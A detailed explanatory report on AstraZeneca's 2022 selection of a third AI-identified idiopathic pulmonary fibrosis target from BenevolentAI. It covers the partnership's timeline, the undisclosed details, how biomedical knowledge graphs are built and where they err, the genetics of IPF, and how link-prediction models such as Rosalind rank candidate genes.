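# AstraZeneca's Selection of a Third AI-Identified Lung Fibrosis Target from BenevolentAI

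## What AstraZeneca selected, and when

On 6 October 2022, the British company BenevolentAI announced that AstraZeneca had selected two more drug targets from their joint research programme, which uses artificial intelligence to look for targets. One was for chronic kidney disease (CKD), a slow loss of kidney function. The other was for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a progressive scarring of the lungs with no known cause, and was the third IPF target AstraZeneca had taken from the programme. BenevolentAI earned two milestone payments for the selections, which are sums due under a contract when a specified event occurs.

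The target entered AstraZeneca's portfolio in October 2022, meaning the company decided to start a drug discovery project on it. At this stage there is usually no drug yet, only a molecule in the body that scientists would like a drug to act on. Chemists still have to make a compound that does so, and the compound has to pass laboratory and animal safety tests before a first volunteer takes it. AstraZeneca was deciding where to spend research money, and any new treatment for patients with IPF was still years away.

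### The two companies

AstraZeneca, a Swedish-British company based in Cambridge, England, had revenue of $44.35 billion in 2022, according to Alliance News' *TOP NEWS* (2023). BenevolentAI is far smaller. Kenneth Mulvany founded it in 2013, and the merger that listed it on the Amsterdam stock exchange in 2022 valued it at more than £1 billion, according to BusinessCloud. It has offices in London and a laboratory in Cambridge, and it works on its own drugs and searches for targets for larger firms.

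BenevolentAI searches for targets using its Benevolent Platform, which consists of a knowledge graph, models that rank possible targets, and software that scientists use to examine the results. A knowledge graph is a database of entities such as genes, diseases and drugs, linked by labelled relationships such as "this drug inhibits this protein".

The partnership began on 30 April 2019, when AstraZeneca (2019) announced that it would cover CKD and IPF. AstraZeneca contributed genomic, chemical and clinical data and its knowledge of the two diseases, while BenevolentAI contributed the platform and the graph. In explaining the choice of diseases, AstraZeneca described the biology of both as poorly understood, which is a reason to try a new method but also to expect difficulty.

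### What IPF does to the lungs

The airways of a healthy lung end in hundreds of millions of tiny air sacs, whose walls are thin enough for oxygen to pass into the blood. In IPF, scar tissue builds up in and between those walls. The lung stiffens, so each breath takes more effort and draws in less air, and less oxygen reaches the blood. The scarring is permanent. Patients often eventually need extra oxygen, and some need a lung transplant. BenevolentAI (2021) put median survival at about three years, so half of patients die within about that time, usually counted from diagnosis.

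Doctors follow the disease by measuring forced vital capacity (FVC), the volume of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. FVC falls as the lungs stiffen. In most IPF trials, researchers judge a drug by how much it slows this decline.

By October 2022 there were two approved drugs, Boehringer Ingelheim's Ofev (nintedanib) and Roche's Esbriet (pirfenidone), both dating from 2014, as Endpoints News' *AstraZeneca taps two more targets from its AI partner* noted. Both slow the loss of FVC. In the year-long trials that led to its approval, patients on nintedanib lost about half as much FVC as patients on a placebo. But the lungs still get worse, and neither drug restores scarred tissue. Side effects are also common (diarrhoea with nintedanib, nausea and sun-sensitive rashes with pirfenidone), and some patients stop treatment because of them.

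Maria Belvisi, AstraZeneca's head of research and early development for respiratory disease and immunology, said in BenevolentAI's December 2021 announcement that the company wanted to stop the scarring altogether and help the lung regenerate. A drug against one of the new targets that only slowed the decline a little would fall well short of that goal.

### What a drug target is

A drug target is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug acts on to produce its effect. The drug may block or stimulate the protein, or change how much of it the body makes. Nintedanib, for instance, blocks several receptors that pass growth signals to fibroblasts, the cells that lay down scar tissue. A drug can also work without anyone knowing its target, and researchers have never settled which molecule pirfenidone acts on.

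Most modern drug programmes start from a target because chemists need a known molecule to test their compounds against. If that molecule has little to do with the disease, even a well-made drug will fail, and often nobody finds out until a large trial in patients. Companies therefore put much effort into target identification, the search for a molecule whose alteration would treat a given disease. The search is especially hard in IPF. Anne Phelan, then BenevolentAI's chief scientific officer, said in 2021 that the exact mechanisms by which the disease progresses remained elusive.

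BenevolentAI called every target that AstraZeneca selected "novel" but never defined the word in its announcements. It probably meant that nobody had previously pursued the target for that disease. In its own drug programme for ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, BenevolentAI (2024) described the enzyme PDE10 as a novel target, although other companies had already tested drugs against it in schizophrenia and Huntington's disease. If "novel" has the same sense in the AstraZeneca work, the third IPF target could be a protein that pharmacologists know well but had not tried to target in IPF.

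### The seven selections

AstraZeneca selected seven targets from the partnership between 2021 and 2024. BenevolentAI announced the selections, and each announcement included a comment from an AstraZeneca executive. The dates below are announcement dates; the companies did not publish when AstraZeneca made its decisions.

| Announced | Disease | Running total | Total for that disease | Portfolio, in BenevolentAI's wording |
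|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2021 | Chronic kidney disease | 1 | 1 | Drug development |
| 15 December 2021 | IPF | 2 | 1 | Drug development |
| 17 May 2022 | IPF | 3 | 2 | Drug development |
| 6 October 2022 | Chronic kidney disease | 4–5 (announced together) | 2 | Drug discovery |
| 6 October 2022 | IPF | 4–5 (announced together) | 3 | Drug discovery |
| May 2024 | Heart failure | 6 | 1 | Discovery |
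| June 2024 | Systemic lupus erythematosus | 7 | 1 | Discovery |

The kidney disease target of January 2021 was the first from the partnership to enter AstraZeneca's portfolio. BenevolentAI (2021) said that its platform predicted the target and that AstraZeneca tested it in experiments. The first IPF target followed at the end of that year. On 13 January 2022, BenevolentAI (2022) announced a three-year expansion of the partnership to heart failure and systemic lupus erythematosus (lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues). BenevolentAI did not report the first selections in those diseases until 2024, when it reported the heart failure target and, a month later, the lupus target.

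The third IPF target from the collaboration dates from October 2022. The "third milestone" that BenevolentAI (2022) announced on 17 May 2022 was the third target overall but the second for IPF, because the first target was for kidney disease. Fierce Biotech reported it as the second at the time, in *AstraZeneca collects 2nd pulmonary fibrosis target from BenevolentAI collaboration*.

As the last column of the table shows, BenevolentAI referred to AstraZeneca's drug "development" portfolio through May 2022 and to its "discovery" portfolio from October 2022. In the industry, discovery comes first, and development usually means the later stage, when a company is preparing a particular compound for trials or running them. Nothing in the announcements suggests that the earlier targets had advanced further than the later ones, so "discovery" is probably the better term for all seven.

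BenevolentAI described the platform in October 2022 as able to generate novel targets rapidly and at scale. AstraZeneca's first selection came about 21 months after work began on kidney disease, 28 months for heart failure, 29 for lupus and nearly 32 for IPF. The third IPF target came about 41 months after work on that disease began. These intervals cover everything from merging the two companies' data to AstraZeneca's laboratory tests and final decision, so they don't measure how fast the software produces a list of candidates. They suggest that producing the list was a small part of the work. The announcements contain no comparison to show whether AstraZeneca's scientists would have been slower without the platform.

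### The date of January 2026

BenevolentAI (2022) announced AstraZeneca's third IPF selection on 6 October 2022, and the trade press covered it then, including Fierce Biotech's *AstraZeneca takes home 2 more computer-generated drug targets from BenevolentAI*. Inácio's report for a patient news site, *BenevolentAI Identifies New IPF Treatment Target for AstraZeneca*, also counted the target as the third for IPF. In its 2022 results, published in March 2023, BenevolentAI (2023) listed three IPF targets and two for kidney disease from the partnership. The third IPF selection is sometimes dated January 2026, but no announcement supports that date, and an IPF selection in 2026 would have been at least the fourth.

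The partnership's dates make a selection in 2026 unlikely. The original agreement, which covered kidney disease and IPF, ran until 30 September 2022 after an extension that BenevolentAI recorded in its 2021 financial statements. The October announcement came six days later, so the third IPF target seems to have been among the last products of the original work. The later agreement, on heart failure and lupus, was set to run for three years from 1 January 2022. In its report for the first half of 2024, BenevolentAI said its target work for AstraZeneca was in its final phase, with most of it done the year before, and gave a total of seven milestones. It gave the same total in December 2024.

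This evidence doesn't quite rule out a later selection, since AstraZeneca could in principle have picked another target from an old list of candidates. BenevolentAI confirmed in *Result of Extraordinary General Meeting and Delisting from Euronext Amsterdam* (2025) that its shares left the Amsterdam exchange on 13 March 2025. After that date it had no stock-market investors to keep informed, so its silence is weaker evidence against a later selection than its silence before. But any selection in 2026 would be separate from the one BenevolentAI announced in October 2022.

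### What the companies kept to themselves

Neither BenevolentAI nor AstraZeneca named the third IPF target. Companies ordinarily withhold this information because a competitor that knew the name could start making compounds against the same protein, and AstraZeneca may have had no compound of its own to patent when the target entered its portfolio. Companies tend to become more open once they have a drug in trials. BenevolentAI was freely naming PDE10 by 2024, when its own compound against that enzyme had completed a first study in healthy volunteers.

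Because the target's name is secret, outsiders cannot look up what scientists already knew about the protein, so they cannot check whether it was novel in any sense. They also cannot tell whether a drug that later appears in AstraZeneca's pipeline acts on it.

The companies also released no data. BenevolentAI did not describe the evidence for the target, where its models had ranked it, how many other candidates AstraZeneca had considered and rejected, or any experiments. It had at least stated that AstraZeneca confirmed the first kidney disease and IPF targets experimentally. In the October 2022 announcement, BenevolentAI used the word "validation" only in presenting the new milestones as support for its platform. Its 2022 results list all five targets as "validated and selected", so AstraZeneca presumably tested the third IPF target before choosing it, but what it tested and how convincing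 the results were remain unknown.

One remark in the announcement comes close to describing the evidence. Mene Pangalos, who ran AstraZeneca's biopharmaceuticals research, credited the collaboration with helping to uncover "novel rare variants of complex diseases, such as IPF and CKD". Pangalos probably meant rare genetic variants, differences in DNA that few people carry and that can point to a gene's role in a disease, although the phrase literally refers to unusual forms of the two diseases. The genetic reading is plausible because AstraZeneca contributed genomic data to the partnership. But Pangalos was speaking about the collaboration as a whole, and the remark is too loose to show that this target was chosen on genetic evidence.

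The size of the payment is also unknown. Fierce Biotech reported that the amounts of both October payments and the May payment were undisclosed. A published figure would have interested BenevolentAI's shareholders, but it would have revealed little about how highly AstraZeneca rated this target, because companies normally fix such sums when they sign the contract, before anyone knows which targets the search will find.

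## Gathering the evidence about a disease into one graph

The data behind the third IPF target remain secret, but both companies have published papers on their knowledge graphs, and AstraZeneca's scientists have published on the genetics of IPF. These papers give a fair idea of what evidence the partnership could use and how much to trust it.

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple: two entities and the relation between them. Companies use software to build these graphs because there are too many papers for people to read. The Medline database added over 950,000 biomedical articles in 2020, according to *Comparison of biomedical relationship extraction methods and models for knowledge graph creation* (2022), by researchers at the drug company Bayer. A fact that matters for IPF may also appear in a paper about kidneys or tumours that a lung specialist is unlikely to read.

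### From a sentence to a graph entry

In *Identification of a missense variant in SPDL1 associated with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Dhindsa, Mattsson and colleagues (2021) reported that "SPDL1 was significantly upregulated in IPF tissue compared to controls". This means the gene SPDL1 was more active in scarred lungs than in lungs without the disease. Software could turn the quoted finding into a graph entry as follows.

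1. The software marks the words that name biological things. Here it should label "SPDL1" as a gene or protein and "IPF" as a disease.
2. It matches each name to a single identifier. Other papers call the same gene "Spindly" or "CCDC99", and older British papers call the disease "cryptogenic fibrosing alveolitis". Without this step the graph would hold three genes and two diseases. Builders often rely on a shared vocabulary that groups different wordings under one concept, as in *Comparing methods for drug–gene interaction prediction on the biomedical literature knowledge graph*.
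3. It extracts the relation. From "upregulated in" it produces the triple "SPDL1, has raised activity in, IPF".
4. It records where the triple came from. The method in *Multimodal reasoning based on knowledge graph embedding for specific diseases* keeps the complete source sentence, so that a scientist can check it. BenevolentAI's researchers also dated each relation by the earliest paper to report it, as Paliwal, de Giorgio and colleagues (2020) explained in *Preclinical validation of therapeutic targets predicted by tensor factorization on heterogeneous graphs*.
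5. It joins the triple to records from structured databases, many of which human curators compile by hand. UniProt covers proteins, for example, and ChEMBL covers compounds and the proteins they act on. These records would connect SPDL1 to cell division, the process in which its protein is best known to take part.

Even a correct triple leaves out details such as the size of the increase in SPDL1 activity, which was only 1.2-fold. The sentence also doesn't establish whether the increase helps cause the scarring or results from it. If the graph had only a general relation such as "associated with", it would also lose the direction of the change in activity.

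### Where errors enter

"IPF" is also a standard abbreviation in blood testing, where it means immature platelet fraction. Software that ignores the surrounding words could file a finding about platelets under lung fibrosis.

*A large-scale evaluation of NLP-derived chemical-gene/protein relationships* (Jeynes, Corney and James, 2023) describes this kind of mistake in a public set of relations that software had extracted from paper abstracts. "COX-1" can mean cyclooxygenase-1, the enzyme that aspirin blocks, or cytochrome c oxidase, an unrelated protein that cells use to produce energy. The software had assigned every mention of cyclooxygenase-1 to cytochrome c oxidase, and so linked aspirin to the wrong protein.

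BenevolentAI's own graph seems to have contained a similar error. In early 2020, its researchers added about 40,000 relations from coronavirus papers and then listed the human proteins with the most relations to the new virus. *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021) describes this work. ACE2, the protein through which the virus enters cells, came first with 6,413 relations. CDSN, a protein that helps hold skin cells together, came second with 3,873. One recorded alias of CDSN is "S", which is also the usual abbreviation for the coronavirus spike protein, so the software had probably attributed findings about the spike protein to CDSN.

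The relation itself can be wrong too. Some programs record a relation between any two things named in the same sentence, even when the sentence only lists them. Others don't distinguish findings from guesses. In their discussion, Dhindsa and colleagues wrote that "one might speculate of a role for Spindly" in the movement of scar-forming fibroblasts. A program that ignored "one might speculate" would record the role as established. The relations that Jeynes and colleagues examined weren't labeled as fact or speculation, although those in another public collection are.

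Jeynes and colleagues measured the errors by comparing 157,643 extracted entries with a database of known interactions between compounds and proteins. They gave each type of relation a score that counted both false and missed relations, with 1 being perfect. "Inhibits" scored 0.77, "agonism" (activating a protein) 0.44 and "binding" 0.09. The 0.77 is a modest result, because about half of the entries were inhibitors and guessing would have scored roughly 0.5. Some of the disagreement came from differences in definition, especially for binding. The software also labelled a significant share of the activating compounds as inhibitors or blockers, which is more worrying for drug discovery. A chemist who trusted such an entry might choose the right protein but make a drug with the opposite of the desired effect.

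These scores don't carry over directly to either partner's software, because the public set relied on an older method based on grammar, and newer language models use context to tell the two meanings of COX-1 apart. But extraction is probably more reliable with any of these methods when many sentences describe the same relationship. Of 442 sentences about aspirin and cyclooxygenase-1, the older software classed 280 only as "inhibits" and couldn't confidently classify most of the rest, so a few misreadings wouldn't change the answer. A little-studied gene may have only one or two sentences linking it to a disease, so a single misreading can create or hide the link. Text extraction is therefore least reliable for the novel targets the partners wanted.

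Graph builders accept these errors because papers contain relations that databases lack. Jeynes and colleagues found 161 sentences mentioning aspirin together with the clotting protein thrombin, and many described inhibition. None of the seven other databases they searched linked the two directly. Aspirin probably affects thrombin through an intermediate step, and curators who record only direct interactions would leave out the link.

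### What each partner brought

BenevolentAI brought a graph it had built for finding new drugs. According to Smith and colleagues, the graph combined dozens of biomedical databases with facts that software had extracted from papers. Paliwal and colleagues ranked genes using a version with five kinds of entity: diseases, genes (merged with their proteins), compounds, mechanisms and pathways. Its relations included evidence from papers, differences in gene activity, and records of drugs that had succeeded or failed in trials.

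The published figures for how much of the graph came from papers are hard to reconcile. Smith and colleagues report that nearly 20% of relations were derived "from literature alone". *Repurposing Vandetanib plus Everolimus*, a paper on a childhood brain tumour, gives the graph 1.2 billion relations and attributes 95% of them to unstructured sources such as papers. The 95% figure may count every mention of a relation separately, or include relations that also appear in a database, but neither paper explains its method. If 95% is closer to the truth, the quality of text extraction matters a great deal.

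The graph also changed during the partnership. BenevolentAI (2023) reported that in 2022 it launched a "next generation" graph with improved language processing and added large language models that predict targets from the scientific literature. The IPF target that AstraZeneca selected that October probably came from an earlier version, because a predicted target needs laboratory work before it can be selected.

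BenevolentAI merged AstraZeneca's genomic, chemical and clinical data into this graph, but the partners never listed the datasets. These could include patients' DNA, tests of which compounds affect which proteins, and clinical trial results. Their main value is that a competitor with the same software would not have them. A drug company also holds many unpublished negative results, which could help correct the published literature's bias toward positive findings. BenevolentAI said that new knowledge from the disease programmes went back into the platform to improve later predictions, so the evidence for the third IPF target may have included lessons from the first two.

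### AstraZeneca's own graph

AstraZeneca was also building its own graph, the Biological Insights Knowledge Graph, which Geleta and colleagues described in a 2021 preprint. Jeynes and colleagues cite that preprint for the graph's size: more than 39 data sources, about 11 million entities and 118 million relations, about 80% of which AstraZeneca's software had extracted from text. In *Knowledge graph-based recommendation framework identifies drivers of resistance*, Gogleva, Polychronopoulos and colleagues (2022) used a version with the same number of entities but 84 million relations from 37 datasets. They combined the graph with laboratory screens and patient data to narrow down more than 3,000 candidate genes that might make lung tumours resistant to a cancer drug.

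BenevolentAI's graph was nominally about ten times larger. Size is a poor guide to which graph was better, because one builder may merge a thousand mentions of a fact into one relation while another keeps them all. *Biomedical Knowledge Composition* (2026) argues that the intended use should determine which entities a graph contains and how much evidence a relation needs to be included. A lower evidence threshold gives a larger graph with more errors.

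AstraZeneca already had software for reading papers, its own large graph and staff who used both to prioritise genes, at least in cancer. It still paid BenevolentAI to search for targets in IPF, which suggests that it expected something its own tools did not yet provide. Neither company has published a comparison of the two graphs on the same disease.

### What human genetics says about IPF

Genetic data has an advantage over most other evidence about a disease, because the disease cannot have caused the DNA variants a person inherited. Scarring in IPF changes the activity of thousands of genes, so a gene with unusual activity in a diseased lung may only be reacting to the damage.

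Geneticists usually report the strength of the link between a variant and a disease as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of having the disease with and without the variant. A value of 1 means no difference. For a rare disease such as IPF, an odds ratio of 3 means roughly three times the risk. The figures below come from Dhindsa and colleagues, most of whom worked at AstraZeneca. For MUC5B, they compared patients who had none of the other variants in the table with a reference population.

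| Gene | Type of variant | Frequency without IPF | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUC5B | Change in the DNA that controls the gene's activity | 11% of gene copies | 4.47 (3.88–5.14) |
| SPDL1 | Change of one building block in the protein | 0.78% of gene copies | 2.87 (2.03–4.07) |
| RTEL1 | Variants that cut the protein short | Each below 0.1% | 13.6 (6.6–28.1) |
| PARN | Variants that cut the protein short | Each below 0.1% | 28.9 (9.9–84.2) |
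| TERT | Variants that cut the protein short | Each below 0.1% | 43.3 (12.1–155.7) |

MUC5B carries the instructions for a protein in mucus. Its variant is the strongest common genetic risk factor for IPF, and is found in about 35% of gene copies in patients and 9% in healthy people, according to *Genetic Determinants of Progressive Pulmonary Fibrosis*. *Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis and the role of genetics* reports that early studies found larger effects than the one in the table, with odds ratios of 9.0 for people with one copy and 21.8 for people with two. The table's later figure is lower partly because it compares copies of the gene instead of people. First reports of a variant also tend to overstate its effect, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, IPF is rare enough that most carriers never develop it.

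RTEL1, PARN and TERT help to maintain telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes that shorten as cells divide. Damaging variants in these genes have very large effects, but so few people carry them that estimates of the effects are imprecise. Patients with rare variants in these genes or in a fourth gene, TERC, had telomeres 10–15% shorter than those of other patients, and tended to be younger and to die sooner.

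AstraZeneca discovered the SPDL1 variant. Dhindsa and colleagues compared the DNA of 752 patients with that of 119,055 people from UK Biobank, a British health study, testing 564,159 variants in the parts of genes that code for proteins. With so many tests, some variants will look linked to the disease by chance, so geneticists require very strong evidence. The SPDL1 variant fell just short of the usual threshold in this comparison, but easily passed in a Finnish group of 1,028 patients and 196,986 controls, with an odds ratio of 3.13. Carriers did not have unusually short telomeres, so the variant probably doesn't act by shortening them. *KIF15 missense variant is associated with the early onset* (Hollmén, Laaka and colleagues, 2023) cites a later analysis of combined studies that also named an SPDL1 variant as a cause of IPF.

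### The "novel rare variants"

Mene Pangalos said that the collaboration was helping to uncover "novel rare variants". AstraZeneca had published a new and fairly rare variant for IPF 19 months earlier, in the SPDL1 paper. But that paper lists no author from BenevolentAI, and the researchers found the variant by sequencing patients' DNA and counting variants. In a later step, they used machine learning to check whether genes with only weak statistical links to IPF resembled known fibrosis genes. Two of the paper's authors had developed the tool for this, mantis-ml.

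A knowledge graph would also be an unlikely way to discover a rare variant. It can suggest that a gene is involved in a disease by combining what scientists have already recorded about the gene, but researchers have to sequence many people to find a variant that nobody has reported. The graph could then help by showing what the affected gene does and which drugs act nearby.

Pangalos may have meant unpublished variants in AstraZeneca's data that the joint team interpreted with the graph. Dhindsa and colleagues also searched for genes in which IPF patients carried more rare damaging variants than expected. This was the largest such analysis of the disease at the time, but they found no new genes. That makes it less likely that a new rare variant led to the third IPF target, and nothing published connects the target with SPDL1.

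### From a variant to a target

Drugs with genetic evidence behind them tend to do better in trials, but even a well-established variant is only a starting point. Scientists first have to work out which gene the variant affects, since many variants lie outside genes and may control a nearby one. This step went well for MUC5B because the variant sits in the gene's control region and raises the gene's activity about 34-fold in healthy lungs.

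Next they need to know whether a drug should turn the protein up or down. For MUC5B, the evidence is mixed. Extra mucus protein may clog the small airways and prolong inflammation, which is a reason to lower it. But patients with the variant survive longer than patients without it, and *Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis (IPF)* suggests that the extra mucus may help defend the lungs against microbes. If so, a drug that lowered MUC5B could do harm. The variant may also matter mainly before the disease begins, in which case blocking its effect would come too late for someone whose lungs are already scarred.

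The direction is unclear for SPDL1. The variant changes the protein Spindly, but Dhindsa and colleagues did not establish whether the altered protein works better, worse or differently. The raised activity in scarred lungs might mean that there is too much Spindly, or only that more cells are dividing, since Spindly helps cells divide.

Finally, a drug has to be able to reach the protein and change what it does without serious harm. In their cancer work, Gogleva and colleagues included estimates of whether a drug could bind to each protein, and flagged genes whose loss weakened at least 90% of the cell lines in a large public dataset. Spindly would raise safety concerns because dividing cells use it, so blocking it could damage the gut lining or the bone marrow. The best target may then be a different protein in the same chain of events that is easier or safer to alter. A knowledge graph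 is well suited to finding such a protein because it records which proteins act on which.

### Finding the cells involved

Scientists also have to know which cells a gene matters in. In older studies, researchers ground up a piece of lung and measured the average gene activity across its cells. With single-cell sequencing, they separate the tissue into individual cells and measure each one, which can reveal a rare cell type that the average would hide.

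*Emerging Roles of Airway Epithelial Cells in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes an unusual type of cell that two research groups, led by Habermann and Adams, independently found in fibrotic lungs but did not see in healthy ones. These "aberrant basaloid" cells resemble cells from the airway lining, but also switch on genes typical of scar-forming cells and of cells that have permanently stopped dividing. They cover the patches where new scar tissue forms. The data are public through the IPF Cell Atlas, whose creators hoped it would lead to new treatments, according to the review *Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. In a knowledge graph, such data could replace a vague link between a gene and IPF with a more useful one between the gene and a particular type of cell in the diseased lung. Neither partner has confirmed using the atlas in the IPF search.

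Separating the cells destroys the information about where each one sat and what its neighbours were (*Spatiotemporal Immune-Fibroblast Crosstalk in Pulmonary Fibrosis*). Newer methods measure gene activity in intact slices of tissue. *Spatial transcriptomic characterization of pathologic niches in IPF* reports that one of these methods revealed aberrant basaloid cells alongside scar-forming cells around the airways, next to a distinct group of immune cells. Vannan, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mapped 1.6 million cells from 35 lungs in *Spatial transcriptomics identifies molecular niche dysregulation associated with distal lung remodeling*. Franzén, Olsson Lindvall and colleagues (2024), including AstraZeneca scientists, mapped human and mouse tissue in *Mapping spatially resolved transcriptomes in human and mouse pulmonary fibrosis*. The last two papers appeared well after October 2022, so the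 search for the third target relied on a cruder picture of the diseased lung than scientists have now.

Like the SPDL1 activity measurement, all of these methods show a lung that is already diseased, so they can identify the cells in a scar more easily than the cells that started it.

### Famous genes and obscure ones

The biggest weakness of the source material is that scientists study some genes far more than others. Each paper adds relations to the graph, so heavily studied genes end up with more of them. An obscure gene may have few relations because it has little to do with disease or because nobody has looked for a link, and the graph doesn't show which. Models that learn from the graph can therefore favour well-studied genes.

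Gogleva and colleagues at AstraZeneca noted that mentions in papers "vary drastically between genes", and included adjusted counts alongside the raw ones. They also pointed out that a gene with few papers on a disease is more likely to be a novel target for it.

A graph built mainly from papers can miss genes like SPDL1. Nobody had described a role for SPDL1 in fibrosis before AstraZeneca's sequencing study. A graph from 2019 might have reached the gene indirectly, through other genes involved in cell division, but no published sentence would have linked it to fibrosis. The study found the link because it tested variants across all genes in the same way, regardless of how many papers had been written about each. Such data may have been the most useful thing AstraZeneca could offer a partnership seeking novel targets.

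Genetic data also has gaps, because most studies of IPF have involved people of European ancestry. The MUC5B variant is common in Europeans but rare in African and East Asian populations. Partanen and colleagues combined data from six ancestries, covering 11,000 patients, and found seven new regions of DNA linked to the disease. Only one of the seven would have been found with the European data alone, according to *Recent advances in the genetics of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*.

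## Ranking genes as possible targets

Humans have about 19,000 protein-coding genes, and a company can test only a small share of them in the laboratory for any one disease. Scientists therefore use software to rank the genes by how promising they look on the evidence. The usual technique on a knowledge graph is link prediction, which scores how likely an unrecorded relation is to be true. For AstraZeneca and BenevolentAI, that relation would have been something like "this gene is a drug target for IPF".

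BenevolentAI's researchers have published two methods for ranking genes. Paliwal and colleagues described Rosalind, which predicts missing relations in a graph. Patel, Brayne and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieve to Explain*, introduced a method that ranks genes directly from sentences in papers. Nothing published shows that either method ranked the third IPF target. Rosalind appeared in October 2020, before the selection, and *Repurposing Vandetanib plus Everolimus* lists it as one of several algorithms in the Benevolent Platform. Retrieve to Explain came out 16 months after the selection, although BenevolentAI may have been using an earlier version. Both papers show what kind of list the company could produce, and how good such lists were for diseases where some of the answers were known.

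### How link prediction works

The software represents every entity and every relation in the graph as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The numbers start out random. Training adjusts them until a scoring formula gives high scores to the relations in the graph and low scores to false ones. One of the simplest formulas, DistMult, is:

score = Σᵢ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ

Here the vectors h, r and t represent the first entity (a gene), the relation ("is a target for") and the second entity (a disease). The software multiplies the first numbers of the three vectors together, does the same with the second numbers and so on, then adds up the products.

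The graph lists only reported relations, so the software has to make its own false examples. It takes a recorded relation, such as "gene A is a target for IPF", and replaces A with a randomly chosen gene C. Each training step then raises the score of the original relation and lowers the score of the altered one.

In a small example with two-dimensional vectors, IPF could be (1, 2) and "is a target for" could be (2, 0.5). Multiplying these number by number gives (2, 1), so a gene's score is twice its first number plus its second. Before training, gene A is (0.5, −1) and gene C is (−0.5, 1), so both score 0. The software converts scores to probabilities with a standard curve that turns 0 into 50%.

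Gene A is a recorded target, so its probability should be 1 rather than 0.5. The training step multiplies the 0.5 difference by (2, 1) and adds the result to A's vector, which becomes (1.5, −0.5). Gene C comes from the corrupted example, so its probability should be 0, and the step subtracts 0.5 × (2, 1) from its vector, which becomes (−1.5, 0.5). In practice, the steps are smaller and also change the disease and relation vectors.

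Gene B has no recorded link to IPF. However, the graph does record that its protein works in the same pathway as A's protein. To give both of those pathway relations high scores, training has pulled B's vector towards A's, and it ends up at (1, 0). The final ranking is:

| Rank | Gene | Vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5 × 2 × 1) + (−0.5 × 0.5 × 2) | 2.5 |
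| 2 | B | (1, 0) | (1 × 2 × 1) + (0 × 0.5 × 2) | 2.0 |
| 3 | C | (−1.5, 0.5) | (−1.5 × 2 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.5 × 2) | −2.5 |

Scientists already know about A, so the software drops it from the list, which leaves B as the best new candidate. No paper has connected B with IPF, and its high score comes entirely from its resemblance to A.

Gene C came last only because the software happened to pick it as a false example. If C were an undiscovered target for IPF, training would still have pushed it to the bottom of the list. Paliwal and colleagues acknowledged that treating every unrecorded relation as false is wrong, but they had little choice, because biologists seldom establish that a gene has nothing to do with a disease. The harm to any one gene is probably limited, since training uses the recorded pairs in every round but a particular unrecorded pair only occasionally. The researchers suggested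 choosing false examples more carefully and modelling uncertainty explicitly.

### Rosalind

Rosalind applies this idea to a graph of 322,591 entities and about 2.6 million facts, using vectors of 200 numbers. Yao, Hurle and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting clinically promising therapeutic hypotheses using tensor factorization*, had already used a related technique at the drug company GSK on a three-way table of 21,437 possible targets, 2,211 diseases and 17 sources of evidence.

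Rosalind's scoring formula, ComplEx, fixes a defect in DistMult, which gives the same score when the two entities swap places. That makes no sense for a relation such as "regulates", where the order matters. ComplEx uses complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part:

score = Re(Σᵢ hᵢ rᵢ t̄ᵢ)

The bar over t reverses the sign of its imaginary part, and Re keeps only the real part of the total. Swapping h and t changes which imaginary part has its sign reversed, so the two directions can get different scores.

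Rosalind predicts "therapeutic relationships" between genes and diseases. The researchers collected 128,018 examples of these from three databases and the titles of papers. The term covers genes with evidence only from animals or cells, as well as the targets of approved drugs. For example, one title about the protein adiponectin reducing platelet clumping was enough to create a therapeutic relationship between its gene and blood platelet disorders. A correct prediction in their tests may therefore mean only that somebody published promising laboratory results.

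In the main test, Paliwal and colleagues hid some known therapeutic relationships between genes and 198 diseases. They then measured the share of hidden genes that Rosalind ranked in the top 200 for the right disease. This share is the recall at rank 200, and a random ordering would achieve about 1%.

| Method | Recall at rank 200 |
|---|---|
| Rosalind | 61.5% |
| Open Targets, a public evidence platform | 43.0% |
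| MACAU | 21.9% |
| SCUBA | 21.7% |
| CATAPULT | 14.6% |
| PGCN | 10.6% |

The comparison is rough because the methods used different disease names and some covered only part of the list. The researchers scaled up those methods' results to compensate. For example, PGCN matched only 66 of the 198 diseases, so they tripled its recall. Some of the other methods may also have had the hidden answers in their training data, which would have improved their results. Rosalind still came first on the 40 diseases that every method covered.

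The choice of formula made only a modest difference. On a broader test set, ComplEx reached 65.3% and the simpler DistMult 59.6%. Setting a random half of the numbers in each vector to zero during training, a precaution against memorising the training data, mattered more. Without it, recall fell from 65.6% to 49.1%. Most of Rosalind's lead probably came from its data and careful training.

Training Rosalind took about nine hours on a four-core processor, after which it could rank every gene for a disease in 74 milliseconds. If the partners used a similar model, ranking genes would have taken almost none of their time.

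### Random splits and splits by date

The 61.5% figure comes from hiding relations at random, which makes the test easier than the real task. For example, if scientists first reported a gene as a target for a disease in 2010, other groups may have spent the following years studying related proteins in the same disease. Hiding the 2010 report leaves those later findings in the graph, and the model can use them to infer the hidden relation. This problem is called leakage, because the test includes information that would not have been available at the time of a real prediction.

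Near-duplicate diseases cause the same problem. If the training data contain the genes for one subtype of the nerve disease ALS, a model can correctly predict the genes for another subtype just by copying them. To reduce this problem, Paliwal and colleagues excluded diseases with fewer than 30 linked genes from the main test, since many of those were subtypes.

The usual remedy for leakage is to split the data by date. The researchers trained Rosalind on relations reported up to 2005 and tested it on therapeutic relationships that appeared later. Recall at rank 200 was 23.9%. Some of the drop from 61.5% reflects the smaller training set rather than leakage, because many relations had no usable date and only about 800,000 relations of three types remained. For a wider set of diseases, and counting only the following five years, the best result was 14.7%.

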